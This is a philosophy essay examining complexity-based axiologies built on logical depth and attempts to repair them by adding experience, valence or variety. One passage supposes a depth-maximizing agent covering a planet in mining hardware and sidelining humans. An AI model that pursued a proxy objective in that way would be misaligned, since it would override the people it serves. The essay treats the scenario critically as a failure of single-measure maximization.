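# Repairing complexity-based theories of value with experience, diversity or satisficing

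## What complexity-based theories of value claim, and how their best worlds go wrong

An axiology is a theory of what makes one state of the world better than another. Axiologies usually start from intrinsic value, the value a thing has in itself, apart from what it leads to. Money has little intrinsic value, because people want it for what it buys. Pleasure is the usual example of something intrinsically valuable. Hedonists hold that pleasure and pain are the only things good or bad in themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, most philosophers who have written on the question think that something besides pleasure has intrinsic value too.

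A complexity axiology treats complexity as good in itself, either alongside other goods or as the only one. A world with richer structure, under some stated measure, is therefore better, whether or not anyone benefits from the structure. Part of the appeal is that the theory applies to cases beyond human interests. Vidal and Delahaye's *Universal Ethics* points out that a purely human-centred ethics doesn't settle whether it would be wrong to annihilate a newly found planet teeming with life. The physicist Charles Bennett, whose work supplies their measure, had a similar motive. In *Computation and Civilization* (2013), he asked whether mathematics could help people reach a less human-centred notion of good, and tried out the idea that a good deed is one that builds something hard to replace.

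Complexity-based theories of value are easy to confuse with *complexity of value*, an idea from the AI alignment literature. This is the thesis that human values are complicated to describe, which implies that any simple goal proposed as all an AI needs is almost certainly wrong. The boldest complexity-based theories take nearly the opposite view, that the good is one simple quantity.

Trouble starts when a theory or an agent treats complexity as a maximand, the thing to make as large as possible. A measure of complexity is a stand-in for what its inventor had in mind, such as the richness of a forest or a symphony. The two go together in ordinary cases, but at the extreme a world can score high without that richness. The top-scoring world is then a degenerate optimum, one that lacks what the measure was meant to capture. Defenders of complexity can try three main repairs: count complexity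 only where there is conscious experience, demand variety as well, or stop maximizing and settle for enough. The problem is easiest to see in Vidal and Delahaye's theory, because it states its measure exactly.

### From program length to logical depth

Vidal and Delahaye want an ethics that any agent could apply to any object, including robots, extraterrestrials and mathematical proofs. They first consider the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson's measure of complexity, which is the rate at which energy flows through a system divided by the system's mass. No energy flows through a painting, so a painting would have zero complexity and, if complexity is the guide to value, zero value. They turn to computer science for a different measure.

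The first candidate there is Kolmogorov complexity. Write any object as a string *s* of zeros and ones, and let *U* be a universal computer, one that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of *s* is the length of the shortest program that makes *U* print *s* and stop:

K(s) = min { |p| : U(p) = s }

A thousand zeros have a very low Kolmogorov complexity (K), because "print 0 a thousand times" is a short program. A thousand coin tosses have a K of about a thousand bits, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce it. Random strings therefore score highest, and someone who set out to maximize K would fill the universe with random noise. Delahaye and Vidal (2016), in the companion paper *Organized Complexity*, explain that K cannot be a measure of worth because a program that needs a random string would work just as well with a different one.

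Vidal and Delahaye's replacement is Bennett's logical depth, which is the time the shortest program for an object takes to produce it. A string of zeros is shallow because its shortest program runs quickly. A list of coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest program amounts to "print this list", which is quick too. Objects score high when they have a short description but take a long time to compute from it. Their examples are the first million digits of π, the sequence of prime numbers and a piece of music turned into bits. Bennett (1994), in *Complexity in the Universe*, was more careful about π. He wrote that the second million digits might be deep, but that no proof had ruled out a small, fast program for them.

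A trivial output does not count as deep just because some slow program produces it. A program could run for a year and then print a thousand zeros, but a shorter program prints the same zeros at once, and the shorter program's running time determines the depth.

The simple definition has a weakness because it depends on a single program, the shortest, when a program one bit longer might run a thousand times faster. The version in Bennett (2012), *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, addresses this with two parameters. An object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that computes it in less time than *d* is compressible by at least *s* bits. Compressible programs contain redundancy, which Bennett interprets as ad hoc assumption. So every quick explanation of a deep object's origin is implausible by a stated margin, and depth measures the history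 that the object itself gives evidence of. Age alone doesn't make an object deep, since an old rock is shallow if a computer could simulate its uneventful past in a few steps.

Depth defined this way obeys what Bennett calls a slow growth law, meaning that a fast process is unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. Copying a string, or padding it with zeros or random digits, also barely changes its depth. Similarly, one bacterium is far deeper than a sterile bottle of nutrient, but the bottleful of descendants it soon produces is hardly deeper than the original bacterium.

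A technical objection to depth is that it is uncomputable. One can prove, with enormous effort, that an object is deep, but not that it is shallow. Vidal and Delahaye reply that Kolmogorov complexity is equally uncomputable, yet researchers already use approximations of it in practice. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) raises a harder objection, that some highly organized objects may be shallow because their organization is stored in a long program that takes little time to run. If so, a theory that measures value by depth would undervalue them.

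The philosophical objection is that depth may not make something valuable in itself. Bennett proposed depth as a measure of value in 1988, in a passage that *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) reproduces. His example was a table of where the moon and planets will be each day for a century. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the work of calculating the positions. Bennett concluded that the value of a message is the amount of work its sender plausibly did that its receiver need not repeat. Vidal and Delahaye value the work without reference to a receiver, and it isn't clear that it is still valuable then. Szabo (1994), in *Measuring Complexity*, had already objected that depth objectively measures cost, and that calling a thing valuable because it was expensive repeats the mistake of Marx's labour theory of value.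 The last California condor would cost far more to replace than the billionth cow, but the cow is more useful to someone who needs a meal or a jacket. Vidal and Delahaye could answer that the meal and the jacket are instrumental goods, while they were discussing intrinsic value. But they would then need a reason other than Bennett's for thinking that past computation is good in itself, and their main one is that the idea fits many things people already value.

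### Three imperatives

Vidal and Delahaye derive three commands from depth. The first is to preserve existing organized complexity, because it took long work to produce and would be hard to rebuild. The second is to augment it. The third is to promote it recursively, which means supporting whatever preserves and augments it, whatever supports that, and so on to any order. In their example, a composer writing a new piece is level 0, recording it on a CD is level 1, founding a library that keeps the CD is level 2, and helping a government collect taxes for libraries is level 3. A library's alarm system has little depth of its own but is still valuable because it helps preserve the collection.

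The theory matches a fair amount of ordinary morality. It implies that burning a library is wrong, and that members of an endangered species matter more than members of a common one, since what they carry would vanish with them. It also fits the intuition that someone who would rather read an airport novel than a Nobel winner's might still save the Nobel winner's if forced to destroy the last copy of one. Happiness is explicitly not foundational in the theory, but it matters indirectly, because pleasure and pain evolved to keep organisms alive and happy people build richer lives and surroundings.

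Murder is a harder case for the theory than its proponents suggest. The chapter condemns killing because a human being is a structure of great depth. But the companion paper concedes that a body just after death has almost the same computational content as the living person had, since depth reflects a thing's history and death does not erase that history. Bennett said the same of bacteria, which stay deep right after they die and become shallow only when they have decayed to carbon dioxide and water. On its own, then, the command to preserve gives little reason to object to killing someone if the body is well embalmed afterward. The objection has to come from the other two commands, and so from what the victim would have gone on to make or support.

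By that measure people are not equal. Vidal and Delahaye write that a strict application of their ethics would at first sight assign more value to a genius than to an average person. They set this implication aside on the grounds that people generally assume all human lives have equal value, and that equal rights for everyone seem most compatible with democracy and hence with "global social efficiency". The second ground can be read as an argument from inside the theory, if efficient societies produce more depth. Equal rights would then be a useful policy laid over unequal worth, and would lapse if the facts about efficiency changed. The first ground does not follow from logical depth, yet Vidal and Delahaye let it overrule a result that does. Whether or not this is a fault, their belief in the equality of persons rests on a prior account of value, a judgement of what matters that complexity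 itself does not supply.

They write that if totalitarian societies turned out to be better at preserving complexity and creating more of it, such societies would be preferable. They believe that totalitarian societies are in fact worse at this.

### Five ways to add it up

Suppose the world divides into parts C₁ to Cₙ, which might be people, countries or galaxies. Vidal and Delahaye list five quantities one could try to maximize. They write LD for logical depth. The last two columns show each quantity for two invented worlds. World A has one part of depth 100 and one of depth 1, and World B has two identical parts, each of depth 40.

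| Conception | Quantity to maximize | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | LD(C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ), the depth of everything taken as one object | about 100 | about 40 |
| Additive | LD(C₁) + LD(C₂) + … + LD(Cₙ) | 101 | 80 |
| Egalitarian | the smallest LD(Cᵢ) | 1 | 40 |
| Elitist | the largest LD(Cᵢ) | 100 | 40 |
| Nashian | LD(C₁) × LD(C₂) × … × LD(Cₙ) | 100 | 1,600 |

The difference between the global and additive conceptions comes from how depth treats copies. If C₁ and C₂ are identical, then

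LD(C₁ + C₂) ≈ LD(C₁) < LD(C₁) + LD(C₂)

If a library's value depends on its complexity as a whole, two identical books are together worth about as much as one, because a program that has produced a book needs only a trivial further instruction to produce it again. The additive conception counts each book separately, so the second copy doubles the score.

Vidal and Delahaye decline to choose among the five, arguing that each has points in its favour and that any theory with a measurable good, including happiness, faces the same choice. Utilitarianism does face it, but in a complexity-based theory the choice determines whether a world needs new structure to score well, as well as how the good is distributed. Under the additive conception, the easiest way to a high score is to make one deep object and copy it forever. The egalitarian and Nashian conceptions also assess each part separately,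 so a world in which every part is the same deep object scores very well. Under the elitist conception, a single deep object is enough, regardless of what else the world contains. Only the global conception rewards new structure throughout and gives copies almost no value.

Bennett noticed that, on the global conception, the happiness of many people might be like many copies of a good book, which are scarcely more valuable than one copy. He wrote in his slides that one would like to believe otherwise, and his tentative answer was that people's experiences differ so much that they hardly overlap. A member of the audience asked whether the same was true of trees, in which case beavers do a great deal of evil. Bennett replied that the individuality of experience fades away somewhere between humans and bacteria. That reply is sensible, but logical depth makes no reference to experience. Bennett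 started from the wish to count people separately and then looked for a way to make the measure agree with it.

### What a depth maximizer might build

Vidal and Delahaye themselves praise the Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of payments in that cryptocurrency, as an object of great logical depth and a concrete case in which depth and intrinsic value go together.

The record is a chain of blocks. To add a block, computers try one number after another until a scrambling function, applied to the block, gives a result below a target. No practical shortcut is known, so the finished chain is evidence of all those attempts and is hard to forge. A program could list the winning numbers and finish quickly, but it would be longer than a program that finds them by search, and on Bennett's definition the extra length counts against it as an explanation.

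A blockchain would suit an agent that maximizes depth because it serves all three imperatives. Its design protects the old blocks, every new block adds computation, and the rewards pay for more machines. An agent with a planet's resources could cover the planet in mining hardware and produce a ledger of enormous depth, with nobody there to make payments. Zenil (2018), in *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, makes a milder version of this objection. Mining increases the logical depth of the world without any evident benefit while using up natural resources. He adds that unless humans have a special ability to estimate depth, the theory would imply devoting all human resources to computing it, and that humans may become irrelevant if more efficient means of increasing depth turn up. Zenil does not think the approach absurd, but he would keep depth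 as a general guiding principle and stop treating its increase as an end in itself.

A defender might try to rule out mining by changing the reference computer, but the world would be just as empty. Bennett allowed that depth can differ between a purely serial machine and one that does many things at once. Mining is a search that thousands of machines share, so a measure that allowed for enough parallel work would assign it less depth. The agent would then build different hardware to run a calculation whose steps must come one after another.

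One remark by Vidal and Delahaye would exclude Bitcoin mining. They say that the most valuable scientific theories are those that took the most effort, and add that they mean a "well-formed and well-informed effort", which mining presumably is not. But a program's running time is the same whether the effort behind it was wise or pointless, so something other than the measure has to justify this qualification.

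If a small fragment can hold evidence of nearly the whole history behind it, an agent under the global conception could also lose most of a civilization but much less of its score than one would expect. Bennett once held up a beer-can pull-tab he had found outside a conference hotel. Even such a trivial object is very implausible except as a by-product of biological evolution and a civilization, and he judged that it probably made the ground it lay on nearly as deep as the civilization that produced the beer. He conceded in discussion that the gap might be larger on a serial machine, and elsewhere he counted the private thoughts lost at Hiroshima as a real loss of complexity.

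Maximizing complexity goes wrong in three ways that call for different remedies. Kolmogorov complexity is highest in noise. Depth avoids this problem, but if we add up the depth of each part, the best world is endless repetition. If we instead measure the depth of the world as a whole, we favour structure that nobody experiences, because the definition of depth doesn't require a mind.

### Adding a second condition

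The natural response is to value both complexity and something else. The theory's implications then depend largely on how it combines the two, and there are five common ways to do this.

In a weighted sum, each good adds value at a fixed rate, so enough of one can make up for having none of the other. In a product, the scores multiply, so a world that scores zero on either good has zero value. Under an experience gate, complexity counts only where there is some conscious experience, and more experience makes no further difference. A floor is a minimum that a world has to reach. Under strict priority, one good settles the ranking, and the next good only breaks ties.

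Four invented worlds show how much complexity, amount of experience and variety can differ within a single world. Each world is scored out of 100 on these three measures, in that order. The unread archive (100, 0, 10) holds the output of immense computations and has no readers. The second world (20, 100, 1) contains one happy life copied an enormous number of times. The mixed living world (60, 60, 60) has people, animals, forests and some art. In the varied agony (80, 80, 70), many different minds suffer in many different ways. The second score measures only the amount of experience, so agony counts as much as joy.

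| Rule | Unread archive | Copies of one happy life | Mixed living world | Varied agony | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity alone | 100 | 20 | 60 | 80 | Archive |
| Sum of all three scores, equal weights | 110 | 121 | 180 | 230 | Agony |
| Product of all three scores | 0 | 2,000 | 216,000 | 448,000 | Agony |
| Complexity behind an experience gate | 0 | 20 | 60 | 80 | Agony |
| Floors of 50 on all three scores | fails | fails | passes | passes | Living world and agony tie |
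| Strict priority: experience, then complexity | 4th | 1st | 3rd | 2nd | Copies |

These scores show that it is easy to stop the archive from winning but hard to make the living world win, though they don't show how common such worlds would be. The agony beats the living world on all three scores, so any rule under which more of each good makes a world better must prefer the agony, whatever weights it uses. With variety left out of the sum, the archive wins once complexity weighs more than four times as much as experience, the copies win once experience weighs more than three times as much as complexity, and the agony wins everywhere in between. The living world can't win until the theory takes account of valence, which is how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it.

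Floors do a little better because the living world at least ties for first, though the tie holds only if passing is all that matters. A theory that then ranked the passing worlds by complexity would put the agony first again, by 80 to 60. Strict priority for experience avoids the agony but ranks endless repetition first, and complexity doesn't affect the result because there is no tie to break.

A gate can apply to a whole world or to each part of it. If it applies to the whole world, a single mouse in the archive is enough to satisfy it, and all 100 points of unread structure count. A score out of 100 also hides a problem of units. Depth is measured in computing steps, so a weighted sum needs an exchange rate between steps and hours of experience. Logical depth cannot supply that rate, so the rate too has to come from a prior account.

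### Two tests for a repair

Whatever the second condition is, we can ask two questions about the repaired theory. The first is whether its new best world is still degenerate. Ruling out the world that prompted the repair isn't enough. In the example, the gate excludes the archive, but the agony then ranks highest.

The second question is whether more complexity still makes a world better when the added condition is held fixed. If it doesn't, the added condition alone determines which worlds are better, and the theory is an experience or variety axiology rather than a complexity-based one. Floors are a clear example, because the living world passes with a complexity of 60, and raising that to 90 doesn't change the result.

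This second test has to be run on worlds, because a formula alone makes it too easy to pass. Under the sum, extra complexity always helps, but only because whoever wrote the sum gave complexity a positive weight. Suppose the living world keeps its experience and variety at 60, while a machine buried under a desert lengthens a useless hash chain until the complexity score reaches 70. The sum rises from 180 to 190 and the product from 216,000 to 252,000, yet it is hard to find a reason to prefer the new world. Suppose instead that the extra complexity goes into people's lives, so that their music and mathematics grow more intricate over the same number of waking hours. Many people would call that world better, and it looks like the best case for a complexity axiology, but they may be picturing people who enjoy the music more. A fair test has to hold enjoyment fixed as well, which makes the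 answer much less obvious.

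## Requiring conscious experience

An experience gate excludes the unread archive because nobody in it is conscious. A creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, as there presumably is for a dog but not for a ledger. The idea behind the gate predates all the measures of complexity. In *Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick considered the things people commonly judge good, other than qualities of human beings, and found none that seemed good on reflection without a relation to "some consciousness or feeling".

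Sidgwick applied the same thought to living bodies. He wrote that the processes of life, seen from the outside, are complex movements of particles of organised matter, and that it seems impossible to call such movements good or bad in themselves. He could not conceive of it as an ultimate end that they should be of one kind rather than another, or that they should go on for longer. Vidal and Delahaye command us to preserve organized complexity, which means preferring one kind of movement to another and prolonging it.

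Sidgwick also rejected a theory, popular with some of his contemporaries, that an organism's well-being is its tendency to preserve itself or its kind. He complained that, on this theory, well-being adds nothing to being except the promise of more being. A similar complaint applies to Vidal and Delahaye's recursive command, since something in the chain of support has to be worth having for its own sake. For them, that is organized complexity, but Sidgwick could see no value in it when nobody is conscious.

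### Moore's two worlds

Sidgwick claimed that no one would think it rational to aim at producing natural beauty that no human could ever contemplate. His former student G. E. Moore replied in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that he thought it was rational. Moore asked readers to imagine a world as beautiful as they could make it, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest world they could conceive, a single heap of filth. Nobody has ever lived or ever could live in either world. Moore thought it better that the beautiful one exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it if nothing better were attainable. If he is right, something can be good without being experienced, and it is a mistake to require conscious experience for value.

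The example supports complexity less than it may seem to. The two worlds differ in beauty by stipulation, but they need not differ in complexity. A heap of filth could be full of bacteria, which Bennett counted as very deep, so someone who prefers the mountains may prefer the less complex world. It is also hard to picture either place without imagining oneself looking at it, and this may produce the preference.

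Moore himself soon conceded most of the point. In *The Ideal*, a later chapter of the same book, he wrote that unseen beauty has negligible value compared with the consciousness of beauty. He went further in *Intrinsic Value*, the last chapter of his 1912 book *Ethics*, where he said it seemed that nothing can be intrinsically good unless it contains both some feeling and some other form of consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* reads this as an implicit denial that beauty on its own has value, which puts Moore on Sidgwick's side of the original dispute.

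On the same page of *Ethics*, Moore gave a second condition that a complexity theorist should find more welcome. He thought that every intrinsic good seems to be a complex whole containing a considerable variety of factors, so nothing as simple as pleasure by itself could be any good, however intense. The later Moore therefore required both experience and complexity, but he denied that having both makes a thing good, since bad and indifferent things have them too.

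He also explained why accepting a gate doesn't commit anyone to hedonism. Let *A* be the pleasure in some good whole and *B* everything else in it. If nothing is good without pleasure, then *B* alone is worth nothing, and it is tempting to conclude that

value(A + B) = value(A)

Moore argued that a part can add more or less value to a whole than it has alone. Complexity could therefore be worthless in a world without conscious beings and still make a world with them better, so requiring conscious experience for value doesn't settle whether complexity also contributes to it.

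### Intricate societies and forests with nobody in them

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a more direct test of complexity than Moore's. Bostrom imagined a technologically advanced society with structures far more intricate and intelligent than anything today, but no being who is conscious or whose welfare matters morally. He called it a Disneyland with no children, because nobody is there to benefit. An agent that maximized complexity would have little reason to want anything else, since this society keeps inventing and building more. Some enthusiasts for the growth of intelligence agree that such a society would be a failure, including the technology writer Daniel Faggella, who insists that any successor to humanity be conscious. A defender of complexity can still call this society good, but would then have to choose it over a modest world with people in it if the gap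 in complexity were large enough.

Environmental philosophers resist the experience requirement for a different reason, which is that most living things probably don't feel anything. *The Moral Worth of Creatures* (Benzoni 2009) sets out the philosopher Holmes Rolston's argument at length. Rolston distinguishes what a thing is good for from what its own good is. A trillium, a woodland flower, takes in resources and defends its life, so it has a good of its own even though it has no experience. Rolston concludes that the flower has intrinsic value and that moral agents ought to respect it. He sees no contradiction in value that nobody experiences, such as the value of undiscovered vitamins or of the genes that once helped dinosaurs.

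J. Baird Callicott replies that there is no value without a valuer, but he separates the source of value from its location. Human consciousness is the source, yet when a person values a forest for its own sake, the forest has the value. On this view, someone must care about the forest but need not experience its intricacy. An unread archive would likewise have value if one living person treasured it for itself.

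Benzoni thinks both theories fail. Against Rolston, he points out that a thing can have a good of its own without anyone owing it consideration. Thomas Aquinas, for example, held that every creature is good insofar as it exists, but also that people may use animals as they please. Against Callicott, he argues that if human sentiment confers value, then different cultures confer it on different things, and nothing settles which is right. He proposes instead, following Alfred North Whitehead's metaphysics, that subjects of experience exist at every level of nature, down to electrons, and that most are not conscious. He regards rocks and oceans as mere aggregates of subjects.

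Under that proposal, almost everything would meet the experience requirement, including mining hardware, since it is full of electrons. Benzoni's main argument for the proposal is that "entities without experience exist" is a purely negative claim, and so has no meaning. But someone who says that a rock has no experience is also saying that there is a rock, with a mass and a shape. By Benzoni's own account, a statement with that much positive content is an ordinary factual one.

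None of the three says that nature without conscious experience matters because it is complex. Rolston's reason is that organisms, from bacteria to redwoods, have a good of their own. Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh (2022) note in *Nonhuman Value* that artificial organisms, if they can be made, might value their own lives in the way Rolston describes. A very simple self-maintaining machine could then have intrinsic value while Bostrom's most elaborate structures had none.

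### Three versions of the gate

The requirement of conscious experience can take at least three forms. It could mean that someone must experience the complex object (perceived complexity). It could count the complexity of the experience and ignore the object (complexity of experience). Or it could count all the complexity of any being capable of experience, whether or not the being feels it (complexity of the experiencer).

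| Version | What counts if one mouse lives in the archive | What counts in a person's intricate torment |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived complexity | whatever structure the mouse notices | the structure the victim notices |
| Complexity of experience | the mouse's own experience | the torment itself |
| Complexity of the experiencer | the mouse's brain and body | the victim's brain and body |

All three improve on requiring only that a world contain some conscious experience, because a single mouse would then be enough to make the entire archive's complexity count. Perceived complexity is the closest to ordinary thinking about art, but it needs a rule about how much the perceiver must take in. Moore, in *The Ideal*, described a man who hears every note of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony but none of the melodic or harmonic relations between them. He misses everything that makes the hearing valuable.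 If only the structure that someone grasps can count, logical depth is a very poor measure of value. The later digits of π look random to a reader. A mathematician who knows where they came from understands the short procedure that generates them, but still experiences almost none of the long computation that makes them deep.

One clear advantage of complexity of the experiencer is that it accounts for murder better than logical depth alone. A corpse has no value on this view, however logically deep it is, because it can no longer experience anything. The drawback is that it assigns value to structure that makes no difference to anyone. If one person's liver were twice as intricate as another's, the first person's existence would be better on this view, even if both felt and fared the same.

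Valuing the complexity of experience avoids both problems, and most of the theories that use a gate arrive at a similar view. But it requires a way to measure how complex an experience is. The best-known candidate is Φ, the quantity that integrated information theory proposes as the amount of consciousness.

Suffering is a problem for every version. Suppose a prisoner's captors could cause him a dull ache, but instead combine dread, false hopes, guilt about the friends he betrayed, and memories that take on a new meaning with each cruelty. Under complexity of experience, this is better than the ache, and the captors improve the world further each time they make his suffering more complex. Under perceived complexity, they also improve it if they show him an elaborate machine and make him understand how it works. Under complexity of the experiencer, more elaborate cruelty adds no value, but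 the prisoner has exactly as much value in the cell as he would at home with his family.

If complexity is valuable, this prisoner's torment is good in one respect, and enough complexity could make it good overall. This holds even if torment is also bad for other reasons, which may outweigh the value of its complexity in his case.

### Whether consciousness is good or only makes good possible

The weight on the good side depends on why consciousness matters. Lee (2018), in *Is consciousness intrinsically valuable?*, distinguishes two answers. On the positive view, every experience has some intrinsic value simply because it is conscious. Thomas Nagel took this view when he wrote that if we set aside everything that makes experience better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive". On the neutral view, which Lee favours, consciousness makes good and bad experiences possible but is itself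 neither good nor bad.

A complexity theorist can require conscious experience while holding either that consciousness is valuable in itself or that it is neutral. On the positive view, a conscious world gains value from being conscious and further value from its complexity, before we subtract the disvalue of any pain. On the neutral view, being conscious adds no value, and whatever value the world has must come from the kinds of experience in it.

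Lee tests the positive view with pairs of worlds that contain one creature each. In the first pair, one creature experiences only slight brightness, which is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and the other is in permanent dreamless sleep. Lee finds it hard to see why the first world is better. In the second pair, the conscious creature feels only pain. Anyone who gives consciousness substantial value has to say that some amount of pain, perhaps a mild headache or even a migraine, leaves this world just as good as the sleeper's. By the same reasoning, it could be better for a patient to be awake during a root canal if the pain were mild enough, which few people would accept. A positive theorist can avoid these conclusions by holding that consciousness has so little value that the faintest pain outweighs it, but then it hardly matters whether consciousness has value.

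Lee considers a scalar view the most attractive version of the positive view. It holds that the more conscious a creature is, the more value its consciousness has, so a fly's is worth little and a person's much more. He sketches two possible measures of how conscious a creature is, the number of basic experiences that make up its total experience and the number of dimensions along which that experience varies. Either would come close to measuring the complexity of experience, so the scalar view is nearly a complexity axiology. Lee asks whether some experience is so bad that unconsciousness would be better, however conscious the creature is. If not, some creatures are better off in terrible suffering, with nothing good to make up for it, than in dreamless sleep. If so, there is a limit to the value that consciousness can add.

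Lee's main argument against the positive view, that consciousness is intrinsically good, also works against the view that complex experience is. Some conscious experiences are good and some are bad, and neither kind is more typical. A philosopher living in Hell, where every life is full of pain and fear, might conclude that consciousness is intrinsically bad. That would be generalizing from a poor sample, and so is concluding from symphonies and friendships that consciousness is intrinsically good. Complex experiences also vary, since they include grief and paranoia as well as music. Lee's first pair of cases can be adapted to test complexity. In one world a creature sees a uniform glow, and in a second world a creature sees an endlessly shifting pattern. Neither feels pleasure, interest or anything else about what it sees. If the second world isn't better, then complexity of experience has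 no value of its own, and people like intricate experience because of something that usually comes with it.

### Adding valence

Sidgwick located ultimate good in consciousness, but almost at once observed that conscious life includes pain and isn't desirable so far as it is painful. If all life were like the worst parts of his own, he would judge any tendency to preserve it "unmitigatedly bad". He therefore concluded that the good must be desirable consciousness. The corresponding repair for a complexity axiology is to take account of valence, which can be done in several ways.

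Three hypothetical lives show how they differ. Each is scored for complexity, from 0 to 100, and valence, from −100 to 100. The first life is complex and barely pleasant (90, 1), the second is simple and very pleasant (10, 80), and the third is complex and agonizing (80, −50).

| Rule | Intricate, barely pleasant | Simple, very pleasant | Intricate agony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity behind an experience gate | 90 | 10 | 80 |
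| Complexity plus valence | 91 | 90 | 30 |
| Complexity, only where valence is positive | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Valence, plus complexity where valence is positive | 91 | 90 | −50 |
| Valence times complexity | 90 | 800 | −4,000 |
| Valence alone | 1 | 80 | −50 |

Adding valence to complexity gives the agony a score of 30, which makes it better than no life. Counting complexity only where valence is positive gives the agony a score of zero, so a world of torment is no worse than an empty one. The fourth rule counts the agony as bad, but it makes scores jump oddly around zero valence. If the valence of the intricate life fell from 1 to −1, a change that whoever is living it might not notice, its score would drop from 91 to −1.

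Multiplying complexity by valence avoids the jump, but complexity is then no longer good in itself, because it makes good lives better and bad lives worse. If a grief and a dull ache feel equally bad, the grief is still several times worse under this rule because it is more intricate. Someone attracted to the idea that complexity improves a pleasure of fixed size may not accept this implication for suffering.

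Under either of the last two rules that use complexity, the best world is full of complex, blissful experience, and Moore described something very like it. In *The Ideal* he imagined a single person who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company, none of which exists. He judged this universe greatly inferior to one in which the scenery and company were real. If the theory counts only the complexity and pleasantness of experience, it ranks the two universes equally, because the experiences are the same in both. It also gives no reason against filling the universe with copies of this dreamer. Whether the dream is a degenerate optimum depends on how much reality matters, which complexity does not measure.

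### Two equally pleasant lives

Once valence is part of the theory, we can properly ask the second test question, which is whether more complexity still makes a life better when the life's pleasantness is held fixed. *Psychological Richness*, by the psychologist Todd Kashdan, describes two lives that suit this test. A monk has spent decades in a stone room, waking at the same hour and feeling mostly contentment. A friend leaves good jobs to learn glassblowing, falls in and out of love, and takes the night bus instead of the hotel. Both are at peace with how things went. If we stipulate that their lives contained the same amount of pleasure, we can ask which was better.

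Sidgwick thought that, on calm reflection, we can justify the importance we attach to knowledge, beauty and other ideals only by their contribution to the happiness of sentient beings. He added that common sense praises these things roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce. He could also explain why they seem valuable in themselves. People are happier when they care about something other than happiness, so it is useful for a mathematician to pursue intricate proofs for their own sake, even if the proofs have no value in themselves. He challenged anyone who disagreed to supply a common standard for weighing the other goods against each other and against happiness. A complexity axiology offers a standard for weighing these goods against each other, but not for weighing them against happiness.

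Moore thought Sidgwick's answer was plainly wrong. In *Intrinsic Value*, he compared a drunkard who takes intense pleasure in breaking crockery to a man who fully takes in the tragedy of *King Lear*. If only pleasure matters and the two enjoy themselves equally, their states of mind are equally worth having, which Moore found absurd. Many people will agree with him, but the two cases differ in more than complexity. The playgoer understands something true about human life and admires something worth admiring, while the drunkard is destroying plates. To isolate complexity, we would need someone absorbed in an equally intricate pleasure that isn't worthwhile, such as a conspiracy theorist who delights in fitting every news story into the plot. If that pleasure seems no better than a simple one, then the playgoer's advantage comes from what he appreciates. This fits Moore's view that no single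 factor is always a measure of intrinsic value.

Moore's claim that every good is a complex whole sets only a minimum level of complexity, below which an experience is too simple to be good at all. The monk's contentment would surely meet this minimum, since it involves memory, belief and a sense of how he has lived. If both lives meet it, Moore's claim gives no reason to think that the glassblower's is better.

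John Stuart Mill's doctrine of higher pleasures is more promising. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that we should compare two pleasures by asking people who know both. The higher pleasure is the one that nearly all of these competent judges would keep even if it brought more discontent, and would not trade for any amount of the other. Mill believed that they favour the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral feelings. These tend to be complex, so the theorist could say that complexity makes a pleasure higher.

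The judges' verdicts don't fit that explanation very well. Someone who knows both may prefer an evening with an old friend to an afternoon with the tax code, however intricate the code and however enjoyable the afternoon. Mill attributed the judges' preference to a sense of dignity, which makes people unwilling to sink into a lower kind of existence. He also wrote that a being of higher faculties needs more to make it happy and can suffer in more ways. If so, that is a reason to protect such beings, but it doesn't support the idea that complexity is good regardless of how it feels.

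### What people say they want

Mill's test is partly empirical, and psychologists have since done similar work. In *A psychologically rich life* (2021), Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate propose that psychological richness is an aspect of a good life distinct from happiness and meaning. They define a rich life as one with a variety of interesting and perspective-changing experiences, which need not be pleasant. This is probably the closest concept in psychology to complexity of experience.

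Oishi's team asked people in nine countries about their ideal lives. *An Infectious Silver Lining*, a later study of richness after COVID infection, puts the sample at almost 4,000. When participants had to choose one kind of life, between 49.7 and 69.9 percent in each country chose a happy one and between 14.2 and 38.5 percent a meaningful one, according to Scientific American. A rich life came last, chosen by 7 percent in Singapore, 16 percent in Japan, Korea and India, and 17 percent in Germany, according to Quartz. The team also asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they regretted most, and whether undoing it would have made their lives happier, more meaningful or richer. About 28 percent of the Americans and 35 percent of the Koreans said richer.

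The researchers used obituaries to check whether such lives exist outside questionnaires. Oishi told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that research assistants who did not know the hypotheses coded every obituary the *New York Times* published in June 2016. Some of the dead had led happy lives, some meaningful lives and some rich lives, and the team found the same in newspapers from Charlottesville and Singapore.

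There is good evidence that richness is distinct from feeling good. In two studies, of 158 and 435 people, Oishi and Cha (2026), in *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, looked for the emotions that best distinguished happy, meaningful and rich lives. Grief was among the emotions that marked a rich life in both studies, while satisfaction and a lack of regret marked a happy one. *Psychological richness as a distinct dimension of well-being* links richness to more physical symptoms, more family worries and a tendency to isolate, but also to greater resilience and confidence in coping. If some people would choose such a life over a happy one, they apparently want something from experience besides pleasantness.

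It is less clear what they want. The questionnaire for richness may measure more than one thing. In *The Psychologically Rich Life Questionnaire in China*, the last four of the 17 items formed a separate factor, which the researchers called life mundaneness. Kashdan describes a draft reanalysis of the original data that found four or five factors. He adds that when Oishi's team asked people to describe an ideal life in their own words, they mentioned family, work, money and peace, and that richness mostly came up once the researchers gave them a checklist that included it. The definition of richness also includes more than complexity. Finding an experience interesting is already a favourable response to it, and a change of perspective sounds valuable partly because people imagine a change for the better.

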